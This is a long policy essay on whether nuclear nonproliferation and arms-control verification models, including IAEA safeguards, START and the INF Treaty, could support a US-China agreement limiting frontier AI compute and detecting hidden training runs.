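# Can a nonproliferation-style regime bind the United States and China on AI?

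## Two models of nuclear agreement and the question for AI

A nonproliferation regime is a set of rules and inspections meant to stop states that lack a dangerous technology from acquiring it. In an arms-control agreement, rivals that already have a weapon agree to limit its numbers, types or testing. Governments created both for nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Inspectors checked countries without the bomb more closely than the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other.

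People who want international limits on artificial intelligence (AI) borrow from both nuclear models. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Current ideas range from an AI counterpart of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, to a version of nuclear deterrence. Many critics think the comparison is poor because nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses across the economy, private firms do much of the research, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz replies that a precedent can be useful even where it would not transfer, because finding out why a nuclear rule would fail for AI is instructive.

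The hardest case is the United States and China, the two countries that build the most capable AI models. Could they bind each other to limits, and how closely would each have to watch the other?

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It has 191 states parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Only India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea are outside it, according to the Congressional Research Service's catalogue of treaties, *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025).

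Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China meet that definition. All other members are non-nuclear-weapon states. A country that built its first bomb after the cut-off date could join only by giving it up. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan joined as non-nuclear-weapon states in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union's collapse had left nuclear weapons on their soil.

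The non-nuclear states have the heavier duties. Under Article II they promise not to receive nuclear weapons from anyone, make them, or seek help in making them. Under Article III they must accept safeguards, meaning the IAEA's accounting, inspection and surveillance of nuclear material. Safeguards cover all the material in a country's peaceful nuclear activities, wherever it conducts them.

The five nuclear-weapon states promise much less than the non-nuclear states. Article I forbids them to hand nuclear weapons to anyone or to help a non-nuclear state get them. The treaty does not cap their arsenals or require them to accept inspectors. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament and an end to the arms race, but it sets no timetable and provides for no inspectors. In return for their restraint, the non-nuclear states also get Article IV, which affirms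 their right to peaceful nuclear energy and promises them access to equipment and know-how. Any party can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea left in 2003.

Many non-nuclear states think the five nuclear-weapon states have not kept their side of this bargain. The May 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without consensus, though the legal duties remain in force.

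The United States and China both belong to the NPT's privileged class, the nuclear-weapon states, and the treaty has never obliged either to open its weapons programme to the other. A "nonproliferation-style" deal on AI could therefore mean two very different things. The two powers might keep their own frontier AI and jointly police third countries, which would follow the NPT fairly closely. Or they might accept inspections of themselves as searching as those that Article III requires of non-nuclear-weapon states, an arrangement for which the NPT offers no precedent.

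### The superpower treaties

Washington and Moscow limited their own arsenals through a separate series of two-party agreements. The table lists the main ones, drawn from the Congressional Research Service's catalogue and *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, a history of nuclear inspection by Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026).

| Agreement | Signed | Main limit | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972 | Freeze on launchers for long-range missiles: 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet on land, up to 710 and 950 on submarines | A five-year stopgap; in 1977 both sides agreed to keep observing it |
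| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972 | Two missile-defence sites each, with up to 100 interceptor launchers per site; one site each under a 1974 protocol | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| SALT II | 1979 | 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers each, falling to 2,250 | Never ratified |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Lapsed in 2019 after a dispute over a Russian cruise missile |
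| START I | 1991 | 6,000 warheads, under agreed counting rules, on 1,600 missiles and bombers each | In force from 1994, expired in 2009 |
| START II | 1993 | 3,000 to 3,500 warheads each | Never took effect |
| Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty | 2002 | 1,700 to 2,200 strategic warheads each | New START superseded it |
| New START | 2010 | 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each | Expired in February 2026 |

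Most of these limits apply to missiles, launchers and bombers, or to the warheads attributed to them. They mostly don't cover warheads in storage. As Mayhew and colleagues explain, the negotiators cared about the military balance, and above all about whether either side could disarm the other in a surprise attack, for which stored warheads are no use.

Equal limits did not come automatically either. SALT I left the Soviet Union with more launchers on land and at sea. Congress objected and passed the Jackson amendment, which required equal limits in all future agreements. The later treaties set the same ceiling for both sides. In the INF Treaty that ceiling was zero, so the Soviet Union had to eliminate about 1,750 missiles and the United States 846.

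*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) treats bans on nuclear testing as a third family of agreements, alongside nonproliferation and arms limits. The history of the first test ban bears on AI. The United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on all nuclear tests but could not agree on the number of on-site inspections. In 1963 they settled for banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which each could monitor from a distance, and they continued testing underground.

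China is not a party to any of the agreements in the table. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts its arsenal at a little over 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. This smaller arsenal gives China less reason to accept a ceiling. The three countries agreed in November 2026 to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their joint statement laid out no steps towards limits, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out.

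### Frontier AI and compute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Such a model is a huge set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training sets these weights. Thousands of specialised chips run example data through the model, measure how far off its output is, adjust the weights slightly, and repeat this an enormous number of times. Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI models, counted in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOPs).

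Proposed limits usually target compute because the other inputs to AI are harder to control. People can copy data and algorithms, and researchers can change jobs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) compares these inputs on four properties: how easily outsiders can detect the input, deny someone access to it and count it, and how few suppliers it has. Compute scored high on all four. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, only the Dutch firm ASML builds the lithography machines the process needs, and three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory. It estimates the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million.

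Getting weapon-usable uranium or plutonium is the hardest step in making a bomb, as Baker notes, and designing and assembling the device is simple by comparison, so IAEA inspectors concentrate on the material. Chips are a similar bottleneck for AI, but they differ in two troublesome ways. First, uranium and plutonium emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track, while a chip in a warehouse gives off nothing comparable. Second, as algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach a given capability, so a stock of chips that looks harmless today may be enough for a violation a few years from now.

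One common approach sets a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a violation becomes possible, and monitors every collection of chips that could exceed it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) acknowledges that compute is a stand-in for danger, since the size of a training run is only sometimes a guide to how dangerous the resulting model is. The paper uses compute because inspectors might be able to check it, whereas nobody yet knows how to write a treaty around "dangerous" itself. Such limits have to catch hidden runs, which are large training runs or research programmes that one party keeps from the other in breach of an agreement.

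Some proposals already mix the two nuclear traditions. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have the United States and China each run its own verification effort, and its clause on satellites and other remote sensing takes its wording from the ABM Treaty.

### The argument against a strict deal

Two standards of verification come out of the nuclear record. The strict standard aims to catch even one bomb's worth of cheating, in time to act, including at undeclared sites. The tolerant standard aims to catch only violations large enough to change the military balance. With those terms, a sceptic can argue that no safe AI agreement between the two powers is available:

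1. A small hidden AI violation could be decisive, so detection must be strict.
2. Stronger states have imposed strict detection only on weaker ones.
3. The United States and China are peers: neither can coerce the other at acceptable cost, or outpace it so far that its consent is unnecessary.
4. So only the tolerant standard is available between them, and it is not enough.

The first premise is about technology. Some cheating was tolerable under START I because each side had thousands of warheads, and a few more would have changed little. The Congressional Research Service describes the treaty's inspections as designed to deter and detect "militarily significant violations", and acknowledges that a determined cheater could probably hide some types of breach. If one hidden training run could produce an AI system that gave its owner a lasting advantage, that run would be more like a country's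 first bomb than like one extra warhead in a superpower's arsenal. Whether AI works that way is an empirical question that is far from settled.

The historical record gives Premise 2 a good deal of support. The NPT's inspections fall on the states without the bomb. The 1963 negotiators, rivals of roughly equal standing, gave up on a full test ban when they could not agree on inspections. Hatz, citing work by Boudreaux and colleagues, adds the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activity under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to cement American dominance. On this account, the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both stood to gain from keeping the bomb away from everyone else. Still, "imposed" is a strong word for a treaty that states chose to ratify and that promised them something in return.

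The third premise could fail in America's favour. Scher and Thiergart accept that international cooperation might be unnecessary, at least in the short term, if strong export controls on chips and very strong security around model weights preserved the American lead. The United States could then govern frontier AI through domestic law, and China would not be the kind of peer the argument requires.

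Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if states will never accept from an equal what none has accepted so far. Precedents are evidence of what governments will agree to, but these governments were responding to the stakes of nuclear weapons in particular decades. Baker is more hopeful than the sceptic, finding that with substantial preparation, the main foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI rules would be no greater than those nuclear inspectors have already managed. His case covers only training on large numbers of specialised chips, and it depends on inspection methods that engineers have yet to perfect.

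### Equality and strictness are separate questions

Much of the argument's appeal comes from conflating whether the parties owe the same duties with how small a violation inspectors are supposed to find. The NPT sets unequal duties and aims to detect small violations, whereas START I set equal duties and accepted that small violations might be missed. This contrast is weak evidence that strict verification requires unequal duties.

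| | Strict detection | Tolerant detection |
|---|---|---|
| **Unequal obligations** | Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | SALT I Interim Agreement (1972) |
| **Equal obligations** | In dispute | START I (1991) |

"Strict" in the table describes what the inspections are meant to do, which can differ from what they have caught. SALT I, an unusual case, set different ceilings for the two sides, yet each checked the other only with satellites and other intelligence. Unequal duties therefore do not always come with strict inspection.

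Because premise 2 says "only", a single treaty in the disputed cell would refute it, although the sceptic could retreat to the weaker claim that strict inspection between equals is rare. At least two treaties are candidates. The INF Treaty banned the same missiles for both superpowers and sent inspectors to bases and factories on each side, but only to sites the treaty designated. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons for all its members and provides for challenge inspections outside the routine system, at places where one member suspects another of making them.

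## What strict nonproliferation verification requires

Whether the INF Treaty or the Chemical Weapons Convention belongs in the disputed cell depends on what counts as "strict" verification. The obvious standard is the safeguards system that the IAEA runs in non-nuclear-weapon states. The agency bases its "comprehensive" agreements with the NPT's non-nuclear members on a 1972 model, INFCIRC/153. Under that model, inspectors aim to detect in time if a state diverts a significant quantity of nuclear material from peaceful use. "In time" means early enough for others to act before the violator gains what it sought. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material at which the possibility of making one bomb cannot be ruled out.

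### Quantities and deadlines

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists its significant quantities and gives estimates of how long a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb. The 2001 edition lists the deadlines by which inspectors aim to notice a loss. Highly enriched uranium is uranium with at least 20% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Deadline for detection |
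|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, in pure compounds such as oxides | As above | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, inside irradiated reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The conversion times are worst-case estimates, which assume that the state has already built its secret workshops, practised on dummy material, and assembled and tested every other part of the bomb. The one-month deadline is less strict, since a state that starts with metal could have its bomb parts in 7 to 10 days, weeks before inspectors were due to notice. The quantities may also be too high. Baker reports that critics think a bomb could take between a half and an eighth as much material, so a state could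 steal enough for a weapon while staying below the amount inspectors are trying to detect.

These deadlines determine how often inspectors visit. The IAEA can accept longer deadlines if it is satisfied that a state has no hidden nuclear activities. Otherwise, they apply in full. Since 2014, when the agency develops a safeguards approach for a state, it has written a separate plan for that state.

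The remaining part of the standard is detection probability, the chance that verification reveals a violation if one occurs. The IAEA aims for 90% for the most sensitive material at declared sites. It also has lower targets of 50% and 20%.

### Why small violations cost the most to catch

Suppose a store holds 100 sealed containers, each with 8 kg of plutonium, and the state has secretly emptied ten of them and put dummies inside. An inspector opens containers at random. The chance that the first is intact is 90 in 100, the chance that the second is intact too is 89 in 99, and so on. Multiplying 20 of these fractions gives about 9.5%, so opening 20 containers finds at least one dummy with about 90% probability. In general, if a store has N containers, d of them are dummies and the inspector opens n, the probability of finding at least one is

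1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b things from a.

If the state has emptied only one container, the chance of finding it equals the share of containers the inspector opens. A 90% chance therefore requires opening 90 containers. The table gives the number to open at each of the IAEA's three settings.

| Dummies among 100 containers | For a 20% chance | For a 50% chance | For a 90% chance |
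|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 20 |
| 5 | 5 | 13 | 37 |
| 2 | 11 | 30 | 69 |
| 1 | 20 | 50 | 90 |

Catching the theft of one bomb's worth of material takes four and a half times as much work as catching the theft of ten bombs' worth. An inspector looking only for the larger theft could stop after checking 20 containers, but checking 20 would expose the smaller theft only one time in five.

Inspectors have too little time and money to check everything. The standard agreement caps routine inspection of a reactor or a sealed store at 50 person-days a year, and Baker puts the IAEA's spending on all verification in 2022 at about $150 million. The agency saves effort by using seals and cameras, which Mayhew and colleagues note are explicitly provided for in the 1972 model agreement. If a seal is intact, inspectors have less need to measure the contents again.

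A thief can also take the 8 kg in smaller amounts, such as 0.8 kg from each of ten containers. A sample of 20 will probably include at least one of the ten, but the inspector then has to notice that it is a tenth short. Inspectors therefore make quick, rough measurements of many containers to find large losses, and precise measurements of a smaller random sample to find small ones. Both methods depend on the accuracy of the instruments. If a test recognises a dummy only 80% of the time, testing all 100 containers still catches a single dummy only 80% of the time. According to the 2022 glossary, the detection probability that inspectors achieve can be lower than the one they selected.

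Inspectors can count containers, but operators have to measure nuclear material handled as powder or liquid, and the books never balance exactly. Inspectors must decide when the gap, which the IAEA calls "material unaccounted for", is too large to be explained by measurement error. They set the alarm threshold to keep the false-alarm rate low, perhaps 1%. If a plant's measurement errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 kg of plutonium, a 1% false-alarm rate would put the threshold at about 23 kg. A theft would have to reach about 36 kg, more than four significant quantities, before inspectors had a 90% chance of detecting it from the accounts alone. A lower threshold would catch smaller thefts, but it would also put honest operators under suspicion more often.

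### Correctness and completeness

Random sampling works only on containers that inspectors know about. Iraq, a non-nuclear member of the NPT, ran a secret weapons programme before 1991 in buildings next to the facilities where the IAEA was checking declared material. According to Baker, Iraq came close to building a bomb, and outsiders discovered the programme only because a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in the Gulf War.

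Safeguards experts distinguish between the correctness of a state's declaration and its completeness. A declaration is correct if all the declared material is present and in peaceful use, and complete if the state has left nothing out. In Iraq the inspectors had concentrated on correctness. Baker cites experts who say the negotiators of the 1972 model left this gap because they expected national intelligence agencies to find secret plants, doubted that most countries could build an entire fuel cycle alone, and thought governments would never accept inspectors with a right to roam. He adds that the experts offer little evidence for these explanations.

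The IAEA's Board of Governors, which is made up of member states, has held since 1992 that the ordinary comprehensive agreement already requires the agency to check that a state's declarations are both correct and complete. Arms Control Law's *On the scope of IAEA safeguards in Iran* (2013) reproduces the footnote in which the agency states this.

In May 1992, North Korea declared a small amount of plutonium, which it said it had separated in a single operation two years earlier. The IAEA (1993) told the UN Security Council that its samples did not match this account. Nuclear waste at the site seemed to come from separating plutonium that North Korea had not declared, and inspectors had not seen the waste that separating the declared plutonium would have produced. The analysis could not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms, so inspectors could not tell whether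 it was close to a significant quantity.

Satellite pictures then showed two sites that looked like waste stores. Inspectors had already visited one, a building they took to have a single storey, but earlier pictures showed a lower floor that landscaping had since hidden. At the other, someone had covered the ground with earth, erased the road and planted trees. Looking for waste made sense because a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, while separating each kilogram produces about 200 cubic metres of waste.

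In February 1993 the IAEA formally asked for a "special inspection" of both places, its first such request for an undeclared site. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military. In March it announced that it would leave the NPT, though it did not complete its withdrawal until 2003. On 1 April 1993 the IAEA Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council.

The Board could act on North Korea without proof that it had diverted anything, because paragraph 19 of the model agreement lets the Board report a state when the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". *IAEA safeguards* (Carlson 2022) traces this wording to negotiators who wanted a realistic standard of proof. Inspectors are unlikely ever to find a finished bomb, and if the system required them to find one, a state could defeat it by denying them access. For the same reason,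 the agreement counts missing material as diverted for "purposes unknown".

It is less clear how far this shifts the burden of proof. Baker sums up the principle as guilty until verified innocent. Under Carlson's milder reading, the Board needs enough evidence to think diversion more likely than not, and must seriously consider any reasonable explanation the state offers. The Arms Control Association notes that the Board is a political body and that the IAEA's founding statute does not define non-compliance. Baker finds that in practice the agency seems to report only cases with fairly plain evidence of serious violations. According to Carlson, it had reported six states by mid-2022: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. A refusal may therefore lead to a report, but other governments decide what happens next.

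### The Additional Protocol

After Iraq, the IAEA first used powers it already had but had neglected, such as swabbing surfaces for traces of nuclear material. It needed new legal authority to go further, which led in 1997 to the model Additional Protocol, a supplement that each state can add to its comprehensive agreement.

A state with an Additional Protocol has to declare not only its nuclear material but also its uranium mines, the factories that make centrifuges, and fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site for another inspection. They can also ask to take environmental samples elsewhere in the country to resolve a question about the state's declarations. An undeclared centrifuge workshop is suspicious in itself, since honest states have little reason to hide one.

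States negotiated limits on these powers. The IAEA must not check the extra declarations "mechanistically or systematically". A state can insist on "managed access", which protects commercial secrets and information that would help others build weapons. If it cannot let inspectors into an undeclared location, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them another way, for instance at a neighbouring site. That clause gives governments some flexibility, which a dishonest one can use to stall.

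The protocol is also voluntary. The IAEA (2025) counted 144 states with one in force on 30 June 2025, including 138 that also had comprehensive agreements. For those 138, the agency can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful activities. EU (2026), a statement to the IAEA's Board, reports that 75 states have this conclusion and that evaluations of the other 63 are unfinished. An unfinished evaluation is not an accusation, but the backlog has not shrunk since 2021, when Baker counted 60 such states.

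The IAEA needs fewer checks on whether a country's nuclear declaration is correct when it is confident that the declaration is complete. Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* gives the example of a power reactor running on low-enriched uranium. The plutonium in the reactor's spent fuel can't be used in a bomb until someone separates it. If the IAEA is sure that the country has no secret separation plant, it can cut its visits to the reactor from four a year to one.

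### The track record

Comprehensive safeguards agreements on their own have a poor record of detecting secret sites. Baker lists Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria as states that built hidden facilities under such agreements without the IAEA noticing. In Syria, the agency concluded that a building had very likely been a reactor, but only several years after Israel bombed it. The record at declared sites is far better. Baker found that in about fifty years no state had tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under these safeguards. States that wanted to cheat apparently thought it safer to build a new facility than to take material that inspectors were counting.

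The strongest version, a comprehensive agreement plus an Additional Protocol, has had no known major failure. Baker is cautious about this record because the protocols are nearly untested. He knows of no state that tried to build or run a secret fuel-cycle plant while under one. In his view, the only known pursuit of a weapon under a protocol was Iran's, though Iran denies seeking a bomb. Inspectors swabbed three suspect sites there, at least some of them after tips from other governments, and found particles of processed uranium that Iran struggled to explain. It is unclear how long the activity had gone unnoticed.

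One detection in one attempt is consistent with a detection probability of 90%, but also with one of 40%. Establishing with 95% confidence that the true figure is at least 90% would require 29 attempts in a row, all detected. A list of known failures also omits any programme that is still secret. Baker suspects that there are few of those, since states that build bombs usually want their rivals to know, and new governments often reveal what old ones hid. The protocols may also have deterred some attempts. That would be a real success, but outside observers could not distinguish it from a lack of interest in the bomb.

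The IAEA's 90% goal covers only declared sites, and no comparable number exists for secret ones. An inspector can work out the odds of detection for a store of 100 containers because the total is known, but nobody can list every building in a country that might conceal a centrifuge hall. Baker finds that the IAEA has no comprehensive process of its own for finding hidden facilities and relies mainly on voluntary tips from intelligence agencies. A state determined to cheat can use secret sites, so the 90% figure is a poor guide to the chance of catching it.

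The main change since Baker's review has been in Iran. In June 2025 the IAEA's Board adopted a resolution finding that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. France, Germany, Britain and the United States welcomed it in a joint statement, the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025). The same month, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but that day Israel and the United States began a 12-day bombing campaign against Iran's nuclear sites. As of November 2026, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran had let no inspectors back into the bombed facilities, and the agency did not know exactly where the new plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

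Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that Western governments accuse Iran of "stonewalling". Iran replies that it cannot discuss monitoring while it is under threat of attack but remains committed to resuming safeguards once conditions allow, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

None of this contradicts Baker's finding about the strongest version, because that version was not operating in Iran. Iran had stopped applying its protocol, and in September 2025 the U.S. government was still pressing it to apply the protocol in full (*U.S. Statement*, 2025). The IAEA has also been open about what it cannot verify. The EU notes that for 2025 the agency drew no conclusion about declared material at several Iranian facilities and could not verify the highly enriched uranium that Iran had previously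 declared. But strict verification is supposed to be timely, and the deadline for unirradiated highly enriched uranium is one month. By mid-November 2026, inspectors had gone 17 months without access to the bombed sites.

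## Why arms control tolerates small violations

American officials admitted that some Soviet cheating might go undetected, but they still recommended the arms control treaties to the Senate because each side would keep thousands of warheads. Neither Washington nor Moscow ever tried to detect violations as small as the 8 kg of plutonium that the IAEA looks for.

### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

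President Nixon used the phrase "adequately verifiable" in his instructions to the SALT negotiators, according to *The politics of verification*, a 1985 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Under Nixon, Ford and Carter, a treaty met that standard if American intelligence would detect any cheating that would "pose a significant military risk or affect the strategic balance" early enough for the United States to respond effectively. In 1977 Congress wrote "adequate verification" into law. The House had suggested "effective", but the Senate thought "adequate" was less ambiguous.

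The standard for adequate verification varied from treaty to treaty. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency listed four things to weigh: how hostile the parties were, how much danger a violation would create, how easily the United States could respond, and what it stood to gain politically from the treaty. Specialists avoided the word "verifiability" because it suggested a certainty they could not offer. Instead, they rated their confidence on a scale from high to very low (Congressional Research Service, 1982).

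Officials in the Reagan administration thought this was too lax. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, they believed that Moscow would break treaty provisions even when it gained nothing militarily, and that ignoring such breaches would hurt the United States politically. They wanted to detect minor violations too, and called their new standard "effective verification".

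In practice it was hard to tell the new standard from the old one. Paul Nitze, who advised Reagan on arms control, defined it at the Senate's hearings on the INF Treaty. If the other side exceeded the limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States would detect this in time to respond and "thereby deny the other side the benefit of the violation", as Hafemeister records in *Presidential Report to the Congress*. This definition again left out minor breaches. In 1992 Secretary of State James A. Baker III partly restored them, adding that the United States should also be able to notice "patterns of marginal violations" that posed no immediate risk. The main test stayed the same, and the Arms Control Association's *New START Verification* (2010) still described the aim as timely detection of any militarily significant violation.

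In a December 1987 speech, reproduced in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), Nitze said that nobody could guarantee the Soviets would not hide a missile. Any hope of such a guarantee would require a right to inspect anywhere, at any time and without refusal, and the United States did not want Soviet inspectors to have that right on American soil. But he thought a hidden missile would be of little use, because the Soviets could not test it, train troops to fire it or maintain a base for it without the United States noticing. A month later he told the Senate that a secret force would also become steadily less reliable (Belcher, *INF treaty safeguards unprecedented*, 1988).

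### The double bind

Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, made the best-known argument for adequate verification when he testified on SALT II in 1979. He said that Soviet cheats faced a "double bind", because a violation small enough to hide would do too little for them militarily to be worth the political risk, and the United States would detect a militarily significant one in time to act.

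A paper from Ohio State University, the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), put numbers on why large violations are hard to hide. A new missile goes through research, development, testing, production and deployment, and American intelligence had a fair chance of noticing every stage except research. Suppose the chance was only 50% at each of the other four. All four would then escape notice with a probability of

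0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 6%

The paper adds that a major weapons programme took at least ten years, so the warning would probably come early. By contrast, inspectors may have only weeks to stop a country from turning stolen plutonium into a bomb.

The 6% figure is optimistic in two ways. It treats the four stages as independent, though a deception good enough to hide a factory might hide the finished missiles too. And a state that secretly builds more of a missile it has already tested can skip development and testing, which raises its chance of escape to 25%.

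Brown also argues that small violations achieve little. Suppose one side secretly deploys 50 warheads above the limit. Under New START's limit of 1,550, it has about 3% more than its rival. Under a limit of 100, it has 50% more, and under a complete ban it has a monopoly.

Percentages alone do not explain why 3% is harmless. What matters is whether the victim could still retaliate after a surprise attack. Imagine that each side keeps its warheads in silos, one to a silo, and that an attacker needs two warheads to destroy each silo. If both sides have N warheads and the attacker has h hidden ones as well, the number that survive an all-out attack is

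N − (N + h) / 2 = (N − h) / 2

If two countries have 1,550 warheads each and neither cheats, 775 of the victim's warheads survive a first strike. If the attacker has hidden 50 more, 750 survive, still far more than enough to devastate any country. With 50 warheads each, 25 survive if the attacker hasn't cheated, but none survive if it has hidden 50 more. The hidden warheads destroy 25 extra silos in both cases, but with the smaller arsenal those silos hold the victim's entire deterrent.

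Real arsenals are harder to destroy than this because some warheads are on submarines that an attacker cannot find. If 20 of the victim's 50 warheads were at sea, those 20 would survive no matter how many warheads the other side had hidden. A country with a small arsenal can therefore tolerate some cheating if enough of its warheads are out of reach.

A proposed ban on producing nuclear explosives shows how large a tolerated violation could be. SIPRI describes a proposal to consider the ban adequately verifiable if inspectors had a reasonable chance of detecting secret production that exceeded 10% of the American stockpile over ten years. That averages 1% a year, or about a tonne of plutonium, which is 125 times the IAEA's significant quantity. SIPRI estimated that 1% of the stockpile was enough for at least 1,000 weapons. Even that might not upset the balance, since the superpowers already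 had tens of thousands. Brown doubted that any president could defend this standard in public. He expected the front page of the *New York Times* to report how many bombs the Soviets might be building undetected.

### Why inspection has to tighten as arsenals shrink

In 1960, Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer who later became President Kennedy's science adviser, reasoned that inspection has to become more thorough as arsenals shrink, because a given number of hidden weapons matters more when a treaty allows fewer. Arms controllers came to call this relationship the Wiesner curve.

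A simple model gives an idea of its shape. Suppose a country can live with a rival exceeding the limit by less than 10%, and wants a 90% chance of catching a violation of that size. If inspectors have the same independent chance p of finding each hidden warhead, their chance of finding at least one out of h is

1 − (1 − p)^h

The table shows how large p has to be.

| Warheads allowed per side | A 10% violation | Chance needed of finding each hidden warhead |
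|---|---|---|
| 6,000 (START I) | 600 | 0.4% |
| 1,550 (New START) | 155 | 1.5% |
| 500 | 50 | 4.5% |
| 100 | 10 | 21% |
| 10 | 1 | 90% |

Under START I's warhead limit, inspectors could miss 99.6% of illegal warheads and still detect a violation large enough to matter. If the limit were ten warheads, they would need a 90% chance of detecting a single extra bomb anywhere in the country. The IAEA uses that detection probability for a single bomb, but even it doesn't aim for 90% across a whole country.

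The history of the treaties seems to contradict Wiesner, but no pair of nuclear rivals has yet agreed to go down to the hundreds of warheads, where the model's requirements climb steeply. Between START I and New START the limit fell from 6,000 warheads to 1,550, which is still on the flat part of the curve, and the two governments made inspection simpler and cheaper. The intervening 2002 treaty had no verification provisions of its own. The Congressional Research Service gives two reasons for New START's lighter regime. After 15 years of inspections the United States knew far more about Russia's missiles, and it thought Russia had little to gain from cheating, since Russia's forces would shrink anyway as its weapons aged. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* objected, like Wiesner, that verification becomes more important at low numbers, and added that negotiators had built START I's measures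 for a limit of 6,000.

If arsenals were cut to near zero, inspectors would also need to know how many weapons each side had at the start. Before START I took effect, the United States did not know how many mobile missiles the Soviet Union had built, and worried that it would not declare them all. Nuclear material is even harder to count. The US Department of Energy's own plutonium accounts for 1944 to 2009 are out by about 2.4 tonnes, or 300 significant quantities. Poor measurements and old paperwork may explain most or all of that gap. But if the United States promised to give up every bomb, it could not prove from its records that it had kept nothing back.

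In a 2010 Carnegie Endowment paper on abolishing nuclear weapons, George Perkovich and James Acton accept that verification could never be perfect, but they don't think this rules out abolition. They consider enforcement the harder problem, because even with perfect inspectors, other states would still have to deter or defeat whoever broke the ban. How long a cheater's nuclear monopoly lasted would depend on how quickly the others could rebuild their weapons.

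The superpowers could tolerate small violations because they had large arsenals that could survive an attack. Their equal status mattered little. Two equal powers that agreed to abolish their weapons would need inspections at least as strict as those the NPT requires of non-nuclear states, whose limit is already zero. A ban on one class of missile differs because it leaves other weapons in place. Nitze pointed out that NATO would keep about 4,000 nuclear warheads in Europe after the INF Treaty.

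This weakens the sceptic's second premise, that stronger states have imposed strict detection only on weaker ones. The superpower treaties may have had loose inspections only because the two sides did not need strict ones. It also makes the first premise more important. If a single hidden AI training run could be decisive, the United States and China would be in the same position as two countries with almost no nuclear weapons, however many chips each had.

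### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty survived a clear Soviet violation. A nationwide missile defence would have needed huge radars, which take years to build, so the treaty restricted where each side could put them. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of the country and face outwards. In 1983 American satellites found the Soviet Union building one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres inland and facing across Soviet territory. Moscow insisted for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, but admitted in 1989 that it broke the treaty.

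Hafemeister, a physicist who worked on arms control for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, calls the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk a clear-cut violation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with no military significance, because it would not have given the Soviets a useful ability to shoot down American missiles. He notes that the site was due to become a furniture factory. The United States stayed in the treaty for 13 years after the Soviets admitted the violation, then left to build missile defences of its own.

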